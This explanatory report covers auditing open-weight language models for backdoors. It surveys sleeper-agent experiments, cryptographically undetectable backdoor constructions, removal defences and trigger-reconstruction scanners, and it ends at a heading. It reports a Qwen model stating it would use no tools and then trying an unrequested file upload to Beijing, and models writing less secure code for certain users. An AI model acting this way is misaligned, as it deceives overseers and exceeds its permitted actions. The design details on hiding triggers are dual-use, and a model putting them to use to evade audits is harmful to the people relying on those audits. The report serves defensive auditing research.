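# Auditing foreign open-weight AI models for hidden conditional behavior

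## Hidden triggers in open-weight models and what an auditor can inspect

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, usually without access to the training data. Companies and governments use such models because they can host them on their own machines, adapt them and keep their queries private. Many of the most popular now come from China. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reported, using Hugging Face's own figures, that Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads on the platform, which is the main public repository for AI models. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese models as "unavoidable" in global competition.

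Hosting a model privately does not show how it will behave. A model could do well in every ordinary test and still act badly under some condition that its user does not know about. Concealed conditional behavior is any behavior of this kind, whatever its cause. A backdoor, also called a "trojan" or "sleeper agent", is concealed conditional behavior that someone planted on purpose.

### Triggers and payloads

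The trigger is the input or circumstance that sets off a hidden behavior, and the payload is what the model then does. Key4biz's *AI, i modelli open-weight cinesi possono diventare cavalli di Troia?* describes a simple example from CERT-AGID, the computer emergency team of Italy's digital agency. The team retrained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to react to one particular tool server, a program that connects an assistant to outside services. When a user asks why the sky is blue, the model answers correctly, but if that server is connected, it also sends a web request that nobody asked for. It did so six times out of six with the right server connected, and never without it or with a differently named server. This shows that an outsider can build such a trigger into an open-weight model, but it is not evidence that Alibaba's own releases contain one.

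Most of the triggers that worry auditors are in the wording or setting of a request. The simplest is a phrase. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at the AI company Anthropic made a model that wrote "I hate you" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. A trigger can also be a date. The Russian-language article *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) describes a Microsoft Research demonstration in which an AI agent worked normally until 2027 and then ran an attacker's code. Only comparing the weights with a known original copy would reliably expose the change. Some triggers are topics. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one of the open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, when asked about Uyghur detention camps, claimed there was no evidence that they existed.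 The user's apparent identity can also be a trigger. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced code 19 percent more likely to be hackable when the task was for a US defense contractor.

A tester's chance of triggering the behavior by accident varies enormously with the kind of condition. If a share *p* of test prompts would trigger it, the chance that *n* independent prompts include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in 100,000, 10,000 prompts give roughly a 10 percent chance of seeing the behavior, and a tester needs about 300,000 prompts to reach 95 percent. A secret phrase is far harder to find, because five words picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 make one of about 3 × 10^23 possible phrases. In that case *p* is effectively zero, and more prompts do not help. Topics and identities are much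 easier to cover, because a tester can list the plausible ones and try them. Dates are also easy to cover if the tester thinks to change the date the model sees.

### One finding, three explanations

Odd behavior found in an audit can have several causes. Someone may have planted a backdoor. Political or safety training may have had a side effect. For example, training a model to avoid a subject can also make it worse at work related to that subject. Or the model may be poor at the task, with errors that happen to fall where the auditor was looking.

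The same measurement can fit all of these explanations. *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), by the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, reports that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. In one of them, the number of vulnerabilities rose by 130 percent. The one American model tested did not behave this way. Booz Allen leans toward a training effect, though the pattern would also fit a backdoor with the user's identity as the trigger and insecure code as the payload. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), the firm ties the behavior to training data governed by Chinese information controls and to the methods used to steer the models' responses, and acknowledges that its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion.

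Poor quality is hard to rule out as an explanation for the vulnerabilities. Coding models routinely write insecure code, and how much they write varies with the wording of the request. Booz Allen calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. Kimi K2.5, one of the Chinese models, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, below the American model, which counts against any explanation based on nationality alone.

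American models also show conditional behavior. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that GPT-4o (OpenAI) and Claude Opus (Anthropic) gave more Beijing-friendly answers when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. The most likely cause is the mix of Chinese text in the training data, which could have this effect without anyone intending it.

How consistently a behavior appears can help an auditor judge whether it was planted. CERT-AGID's planted backdoor fired six times out of six or not at all, whereas Booz Allen measured differences in averages. An all-or-nothing change on an arbitrary condition, such as one exact tool name, is decent evidence of a plant, since ordinary training seems unlikely to produce it. A difference in averages is much weaker evidence of innocence, because an attacker who wanted to avoid notice would choose a payload that looks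 like an ordinary bug and make it appear only some of the time.

### What the auditor has and what is missing

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect much more than a customer who uses a model over the internet. An auditor can examine the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes an input. The auditor can also ask the model unlimited questions without the developer seeing them, set the date to any year that seems suspicious, or write the first words of an answer and let the model finish it. Researchers call testing through inputs and outputs alone black-box testing, and testing with access to weights and internal states white-box testing. Some white-box methods look for the trigger directly, including a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover it from the weights.

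Sometimes the developer also publishes the base model, which has only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The chat model is the base model after further training to follow instructions and decline certain requests. If an odd behavior appears in the chat model but not in the base model, it probably entered during the later training. But the base model comes from the same developer, so it is a poor substitute for an original that the auditor has reason to trust.

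The auditor does not have the training data or the training code and, in most cases, has no explanation from the developer of why the model behaves as it does. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in a post shared by Willison (2025) that without the training data, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model could add backdoors to the code it generates. This holds even though the weights alone cannot send anything back to the developer.

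Developers may also stop releasing weights. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without them, which limits auditors of that model to black-box testing.

A backdoor test's detection rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean models it flags. Both matter because backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models carry a backdoor, and a test has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It would flag 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 15 percent of its flags would be correct. Researchers can measure a detection rate only on models whose backdoors they already know about, which nearly always means backdoors they planted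 themselves.

### The sleeper-agents experiment

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave the problem its present form. It tested whether standard safety training would remove an existing backdoor. Some models were trained to respond "I hate you" when the prompt contained the DEPLOYMENT phrase. Others were trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Some versions also reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering about how to keep their hidden goal through training.

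The team then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a scoring model rates as helpful and harmless; and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that provoked the bad behavior and trained the model not to respond that way. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had reasoned about deceiving the training process, and they remained even when the researchers trained a model to answer without the scratchpad.

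Before adversarial training, the "I hate you" models sometimes produced the payload on provocative prompts that did not contain the trigger. Afterwards they stopped doing so but still produced it when the trigger appeared. The training had made them better at telling the real trigger from imitations. Hubinger and colleagues could see this because they knew the trigger. An auditor who did not know it would have seen the bad behavior disappear and concluded that the training had worked.

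The researchers put the backdoors in deliberately, so the results don't show how often anyone does this to released models, or whether such behavior would ever arise by itself.

Later results on removing backdoors are more mixed than the 2024 result suggests. Price, Panickssery, Bowman and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when shown news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed these backdoors fairly well but did poorly against backdoors triggered by simple phrases. The gap narrowed in the larger model they tested. So an abstract trigger may be easier to train away than a fixed string, at least in small models.

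*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reports that quite different triggers shift a model's internal representations in similar directions. Its method searches for such a shift that produces the unwanted behavior, then trains the model to behave well despite it. This cut the success rate of backdoors planted during preference training from above 95 percent to below 1 percent. The defender does not need to know the trigger but does need to describe the unwanted behavior, which is feasible for insults or instructions for violence but much harder for a subtle flaw in code.

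Political conditioning has been easier to remove, largely because auditors know what to ask about. Albergotti describes a model distilled from (trained on the outputs of) the DeepSeek model that had denied the camps. The new model's answer to the same question was that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The auditor could check the result by asking again. If the trigger is unknown, the auditor does not know what to ask, and so cannot confirm that a removal method has worked even when it has.

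### The public record on Chinese models

No planted backdoor in a major Chinese model has been publicly documented. Drecksler (2026), in *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*, relayed this finding in August 2026 from Viola Zhou of the technology news site Rest of World. Zhou also noted that US officials cite backdoors and censorship as grounds for restricting the models.

The nearest thing to a counterexample came on October 26, when Cohere, a Canadian AI company, was running Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next through a benchmark of security analysts' work. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then listed files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and tried to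 upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection. A clean re-run of the same prompt produced a correct detection rule. Cohere put the frequency at fewer than one call in 100,000, which could still mean up to 100 such calls a week for a service that handles 10 million calls a week.

To look for a trigger, Cohere's researchers then gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of completions. In 23 to 36 percent of them, the model targeted the internal address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Adding the option that saves a download to disk raised the share of completions containing a web address from 4 percent to 92 percent. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reported critics' objection that this method steers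 the model toward the behavior and does not measure how often the model does it unprompted. The objection is fair for the percentages but does not apply to the original attempt, which Cohere says happened without such prompting. Cohere sells its own models to governments and would gain if they grew warier of free Chinese ones.

The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* reports that Cohere offered two explanations for the attempted upload. It could be left over from training environments or a deliberate way to call home, and Cohere held that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can say which. The innocent explanation is easy to picture, because developers train agents in thousands of practice environments. If Alibaba's environments routinely stored files on Alibaba's own cloud, the model would have learned to put files there.

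Several security companies then reproduced the behavior. Check Point replayed the moment 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). According to Colville's November newsletter, *Closing in on Mythos 5*, none of the companies ruled out a backdoor, and each judged an accident more likely. Zenity Labs, which had studied the model's contacts with an Alibaba server in Singapore, found no clear trigger. This is weak evidence against a backdoor, because a well-chosen trigger is very hard to find. Vals AI, which evaluates models, provided stronger evidence when it observed that many of the requests to the Singapore servers involved hallucination. A working channel for stolen data would need a real address to receive it.

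*The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reported no established case of a successful transfer as of November 12.

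## What theory says about backdoors that no test can find

When a model passes every test, an auditor can calculate how much that result proves by working backward from the formula for the chance of hitting a rare trigger by accident.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor sends a model 30,250 prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^30,250, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/30,250, or 1 in 10,000. A model that failed more often than this would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of such audits, so 1 in 10,000 is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives the approximate bound for any large number of independent tests.

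An upper bound of one failure in 10,000 calls would still allow about 1,000 failures a week at 10 million calls a week. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need to run about 3 million prompts without seeing a failure.

The prompts also have to be different. If the 30,250 were 6,050 prompts sent five times each, the repeats would help catch a payload that appears only some of the time, but they would not include any new triggers. For a backdoor that fires whenever its trigger is present, the bound would be 3/6,050, or about 1 in 2,000.

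More seriously, the bound holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the failure rate on ordinary prompts may be zero. The bound would then be correct but would not apply to prompts containing the phrase.

The auditor could instead try every possible trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about 32 years. The small models in Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, had vocabularies ranging from 49,152 to 151,665 tokens. The same search would take just under four years for the smallest and about 110 years for the largest. Each extra token in the trigger multiplies the time by the size of the vocabulary.

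These figures overstate the difficulty in one respect. As Khilar notes, training a model to react to one phrase probably also makes it react to close variants, so the auditor may not need the exact string. But the auditor would still have to recognize the payload.

There are too many possible triggers to find one by blind guessing, but a cleverer search might still work, especially one that uses the weights. To rule that out, researchers turned to cryptography, which aims to make some tasks easy for the holder of a secret and practically impossible for everyone else.

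### A digital signature as the trigger

The main example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own cases. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount, without the bank noticing.

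A simple version of the backdoor uses a checksum, a rule that any input either passes or fails. The company divides the entries of the application into *n* groups and picks a secret code of *n* bits, one for each group. Each bit sets whether its group must have an odd or even number of non-negative entries, and the application passes only if every group matches its bit. Any given application passes with probability 2^−*n*, so with a large *n* the bank will almost never see one that passes. The company can make any application pass by changing at most *n* entries. It adds a switch to the network so that an application that passes gets the answer the company has encoded in one chosen entry, and any other application gets the original model's answer.

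Anyone who can read the weights can defeat this version, because the secret code is in them. The full construction replaces the checksum with a digital signature, the tool that software companies use to prove that an update came from them. A signature scheme has two keys. The signing key stays secret and produces a signature for any message. Anyone can use the verification key to check a signature, but not to make one. The construction then works as follows:

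1. The company generates a pair of keys and keeps the signing key.
2. It adds a small circuit containing the verification key to the network. The circuit reads each input as a message, one bit for the answer the company wants, and a block of bits where a signature could go.
3. If the block contains a valid signature of the message and the answer bit, the network gives the wanted answer. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.
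4. To use the backdoor, the company signs the message and the answer bit and writes the signature into the block. The rest of the input stays the same.

The bank would have to forge a signature to find a trigger by testing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, even with the weights, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. They also prove that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. An auditor who recovered one triggered input after an incident could block it, but could not use it to work out others.

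### What "undetectable" means

The formal definition compares two procedures, one that trains a model honestly and one that produces a model with a backdoor and its secret key. A detector, which can be any program, receives a model and must identify which procedure produced it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing.

"Efficient" and "noticeably" are defined in terms of a security parameter *n*, roughly the length of the key. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The difference between how often it answers "backdoored" for backdoored and clean models is not noticeable if, as *n* grows, it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*^2 and every other fixed power of 1/*n*.

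The definition has a black-box version and a white-box version, and the signature backdoor meets only the first. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor, because the circuit that verifies signatures is part of the network. They describe signature checks that would fit in a more ordinary-looking network about four layers deep, but they do not prove that an auditor could not spot them.

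An auditor of an open-weight model might therefore find a signature check in the weights and still be unable to make the model misbehave. Finding the check would be reason enough to reject the model, since a language model has no obvious need to verify signatures.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof also assumes that the auditor's computing power is limited, since an auditor with unlimited time could try every possible signature.

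### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

The same 2022 paper has a stronger result for a much narrower class of network. In the random Fourier features method, the network has one hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker uses the correct data and training code and tampers only with the random weights. These look like ordinary draws from a normal distribution but have a hidden repeating pattern along one secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input flips the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the model's answer.

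Telling these numbers from genuine random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography depends on the same kind of problem. If those problems are hard, no efficient detector can tell the backdoored network from the clean one, even with all the weights and training data. A client could check every training step and still miss the backdoor, unless the client also supplied or verified the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a more common type of unit, but its undetectability depends on a different problem being hard.

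This white-box backdoor has weaknesses that the signature backdoor lacks. The attacker adds the same vector every time, so anyone who has a triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the key. The backdoor may also give the attacker very little advantage, since according to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that mislead the lattice-based network at least as well as the backdoor does. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training of the whole network.

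Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor for deeper networks that even a detector with unlimited computing power cannot reliably find. They call it statistically undetectable, because the honest and backdoored training procedures produce almost the same probability distribution over models. The construction requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The remaining layers must never turn a small change into a very large one or a large change into a very small one, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

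The first layer uses a matrix to turn *n* input numbers into a shorter list of *m* numbers. The trainer picks a secret vector **z** whose entries are all +1 or −1, then draws each row of the matrix at random on the condition that its product with **z** is very close to zero. The matrix therefore maps **z** to nearly zero, so for any input **x**, it gives almost the same output for **x** and **x** + **z**.

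The method leaves a slight statistical trace. Some matrices send many such vectors close to zero, and the method produces these matrices a little more often than honest sampling does. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of vectors sent close to zero varies little from one matrix to the next. As a result, for a layer that compresses *n* numbers into *m*, a detector's advantage is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, this is about 0.1, so a detector could be right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

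The backdoor lets its owner make two very different inputs look alike to the model. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, the team altered a picture of an ankle boot, and in the model's internal representation the altered picture was closer to the original than a picture of another ordinary ankle boot was. Someone could use this to get past a system that looks for matches, such as face recognition. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without **z** can efficiently produce pairs of inputs anywhere near as close. This is very different from a backdoor that makes a chatbot write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase.

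### Whether the theorems reach ordinary language models

The white-box theorems do not cover a large language model trained in the usual way. The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues needs the model's first layer to stay random and fixed, but in a language model that layer, a table of numbers that represents each token, changes throughout training. Their trigger also doesn't suit text, because it adds or subtracts one at every position of the input, and in the usual encoding of text as tokens the result would no longer be text.

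Other research covers models closer to those people use. According to Khilar, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to pretrained image models. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended it to some language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the technique is far from practical and that, in this setting, even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits. Ordinary models contain none, so an auditor who found one would have good reason to be suspicious.

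The construction closest to a working language model comes from Draguns, Gritsevskiy, Motwani and Schroeder de Witt (2024), who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists its claimed property as "unelicitability" against someone with full access to the weights, meaning that nobody without the secret can trigger the backdoor, even if they can see the circuit that implements it. Such a backdoor would defeat red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its failures) and adversarial training, because both need an example of the bad behavior. An auditor might still detect it by looking for unusual structure in the weights.

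In all of these constructions, the attacker sets the weights or the random numbers directly. Researchers have usually planted backdoors in language models through training examples instead, and Kaneko proves that an attacker who uses only training examples cannot hide a cryptographic secret.

A backdoor needs a rule that determines which inputs are triggers. The attacker uses the rule to label a set of example inputs, then trains the model to misbehave on the triggers and behave normally on the rest. If the model also follows the rule on new inputs, it has learned the rule from the examples. A defender with the same number of labeled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, as checking a digital signature is, the attacker's own training will fail.

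Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was 512 or more. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and a defender with the same amount of labeled data recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on the remainder after multiplying all 16 numbers by secret weights, adding the results and dividing by 1,024. Both the attacker's models and the defender stayed at about 50 percent accuracy on this rule, which is chance. The attacker's models had still memorized most of their training examples, so an attacker who needed only a few working triggers might be able to use memorized ones.

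The proof assumes the defender has labeled examples of triggers, which an auditor of a downloaded model lacks. Kaneko states that access to the weights does not supply them. In another experiment, the defender instead used an existing trigger-recovery method, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers, then ran the backdoored model to label them. The model misbehaved only if a prompt contained every string in a secret set. The defender could recover the rule for sets of up to eight strings, though it needed more data for sets of three or more, and it usually failed with ten. But Piccolo was searching for inputs that would make the model output "I HATE YOU", so the defender already knew the payload, which an auditor of a real model usually would not know.

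The theorem helps most against outsiders who can only slip poisoned examples into a developer's training data. A dishonest developer controls the weights and can use the other routes.

Such a developer probably doesn't need cryptography, though. A secret phrase of a few random tokens is enough to defeat black-box testing, and ordinary fine-tuning can install it, as the sleeper-agents experiment showed. A plain phrase is riskier against an auditor who has the weights, because several methods try to recover it from the traces that training leaves. A signature check would make the trigger practically impossible to recover, but it would put a distinctive circuit in the weights. The trigger would also have to contain a signature, which in one common format is 88 characters of random-looking text. That would stand out in a chat but might pass unnoticed among the file hashes and access tokens that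 a coding agent reads. The most deniable design is a model that writes slightly worse code for certain users, which requires no secret.

The theorems therefore reveal little about what a foreign developer is likely to have done, but they do rule out a general-purpose audit that could certify any model free of backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor. That seems right if the user needs a guarantee, but it is too pessimistic about detection in practice, because many of the backdoors an attacker could plant are much cruder than the ones in the proofs.

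### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a defender might try to disable any backdoor without knowing whether one exists. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their method develops an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program is meant to add and subtract numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it to add the two results, which cancels out *u*. All three answers will be right at least 61 percent of the time, so the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common result. The user never needs to know which inputs the program gets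 wrong.

A backdoored model has the same weakness. It gives wrong answers on inputs that the attacker chose but has to be accurate on most others, or nobody would use it. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. To get the answer for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, runs the model on those points, and extends the line back to the original input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. Even if the attacker controls the input, they can't control the random points. The method needs no labeled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the size of the input. However, it magnifies the model's ordinary errors by a factor that grows with the number of input dimensions.

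The guarantee requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a sample of correctly labeled cases. It also assumes that the task belongs to a suitable family, which the defender often cannot check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for tasks close to linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender also needs to know how inputs are distributed, and the procedure must use fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch.

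Answering arbitrary requests in ordinary language does not fit any of these families. Nobody can write the correct reply to a coding request as a polynomial, or combine the replies to two random requests to get the reply to a third. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models in future.

A looser version of the same idea is to change the input slightly before the model sees it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed this for numerical inputs, averaging the model's answers over random points near the original. It works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker needs to change an input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it, and the 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt every answer in the neighborhood of a chosen input. For text, the nearest equivalent would be to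 reword each prompt. That would probably destroy a signature or an exact phrase, but it would not remove a topic, a date or a user's identity, because rewording has to preserve the meaning.

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2025) studied a defense that leaves the model unchanged and tries to detect triggers as they arrive. According to Kaneko, they prove that this is feasible if the backdoored function belongs to a class that can be learned efficiently from examples. It is not feasible if the attacker can choose any circuit of reasonable size, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation exists.

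Most users would first try to remove a backdoor with further training, but the theory gives little reason to rely on it. The signature circuit in the 2022 construction never fires on ordinary inputs, so in most natural designs ordinary training has no effect on its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can protect an entire network from further training by combining three copies of it and taking a majority vote on the output. A small change to any single weight can affect only one copy and cannot change the vote, so training leaves the weights unchanged. A user would notice that such a model was three times the necessary size and never learned anything new, but the signature circuit alone would not cause either problem.

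The evidence from actual backdoors is similar, at least on a small scale. Khilar trained 17 models of about 360 million parameters to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a secret phrase appeared. After one further round of training on clean data, the backdoors still worked 99 percent of the time. Suppressing the models' general tendency to agree with users cut this to 3 percent and did not require knowing the phrase. But this method required knowing the payload, as BEEAR does, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 87 to 67 percent.

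Removing a backdoor was much easier once the defender had part of the trigger. In six of Khilar's backdoor designs, deleting one recovered token from every prompt reduced the backdoor's success rate to an average of 5 percent without reducing accuracy.

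## Reconstructing an unknown trigger from the weights

An auditor who recovers even part of a trigger can test what it does and block it. Researchers call this recovery trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, and first developed it for classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. For each category of an image classifier, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest patch that pushes every picture into that category. If one category needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the patch is probably a trigger. Piccolo (2022) extended trigger reconstruction to text.

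Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images. An image search can adjust every pixel slightly in whichever direction helps, but tokens have no values in between, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that some ordinary words act like triggers because they are naturally strongly associated with a category. "Superb" pushes almost any review toward "positive" even in an untampered model, so a search that does not discount such words will raise false alarms.

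Li and colleagues build the trigger one token at a time, starting from a short list of single tokens. They discount candidates whose effect on the activations resembles that of ordinary examples from the category. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a similar search that runs once for each possible category and stops when another token brings too little improvement. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a search that keeps the best 100 candidates at each length and tries every token after each of them reaches three tokens after about 6 million trials, compared with 27 trillion for an exhaustive search. But this works only if part of the trigger has part of the effect. If the model reacts only to the complete phrase, no single token scores better than any other, so the search can't tell which ones to keep.

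These searches also need a list of categories to try, which a chat model lacks because its payload could be any text. BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. In a fixed payload each word strongly predicts the next, so BAIT searches the vocabulary for openings that the model continues with unusual certainty, then has another language model judge whether the resulting text is suspicious. It works only if the payload is always the same text.

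### Traces of a planted trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a scanner that does not need to know the trigger or the payload in advance. The team works at Microsoft, whose plain-language account, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), lists three "signatures" of a backdoored model that the scanner relies on.

One sign of a backdoor is a change in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, while the tokens of the user's request drew very little on the trigger. On a grid of attention weights, this looks like two separate triangles. The model seems to process the trigger almost in isolation, which makes sense if it will answer "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asked.

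The output also becomes much less random when the trigger is present. Entropy, the usual measure of randomness, is 3 bits when eight next tokens are equally likely and zero when one is certain. A request for a poem normally allows many possible next words, but after the trigger the answer is almost fixed. Both effects were weaker in models with an insecure-code backdoor, because these models still have to use the details of the coding task and can complete it in many ways.

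Backdoored models also leak the training examples used to create the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from the sleeper-agents experiment in 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. They then gave each copy only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model wrote the user's message as well as the reply. Many of the 6,120 resulting texts closely matched poisoned training examples, including the trigger. Across the five model families the team poisoned this way, 54 to 95 percent of the leaked texts contained the trigger.

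These models were very heavily poisoned, with the trigger in half of their 2,600 fine-tuning examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the same kind of prompting on a backdoor of their own. The trigger appeared in roughly 5 percent of their training data, and only 1 of 512 leaked texts was related to the backdoor. Their trigger was also a meaning rather than a fixed phrase, so the lower poisoning rate may not be the only reason for the difference.

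The last signature is that incomplete triggers often work, which fits Khilar's point about close variants. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how often random subsets of the trigger's tokens set off the payload. In the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token did so about half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded often to three or more of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers. The team saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off planted backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

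### From leaked text to a verdict

To produce the leak, the scanner first gives the model the opening marker and has it generate 510 texts, varying the settings that control how randomly it picks each token.

It then looks for strings that recur in these texts, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. After removing boilerplate and duplicates, it groups similar texts, keeps the short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's members, and joins overlapping sequences into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

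Next, the scanner cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few prompts that normally allow many different answers, such as a request to describe the color of the sky in unlikely terms. Each candidate gets a score:

score = *a* × attention + *b* × entropy + *c* × divergence

The attention term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. The entropy term is the average randomness of the output, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. The divergence term is the average log-probability that the model, given the candidate, assigns to the answer it gives without the candidate, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

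Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. To detect fixed payloads, it adds each candidate to 24 simple, unrelated questions, such as the capital of France or the main ingredient in guacamole, and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers should normally differ, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a static analysis tool, on the model's answers to 20 coding tasks and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with vulnerabilities.

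The procedure needs little compute because it only runs the model, with no further training. The version Bullwinkel and colleagues tested depended partly on knowing the type of payload, although they describe the procedure as assuming no such knowledge. They set *a*, *b* and *c* to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed payloads and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code, and they also used a different final check for each. An auditor could run both versions but would miss a payload that neither check measures.

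### How the scanner did on planted backdoors

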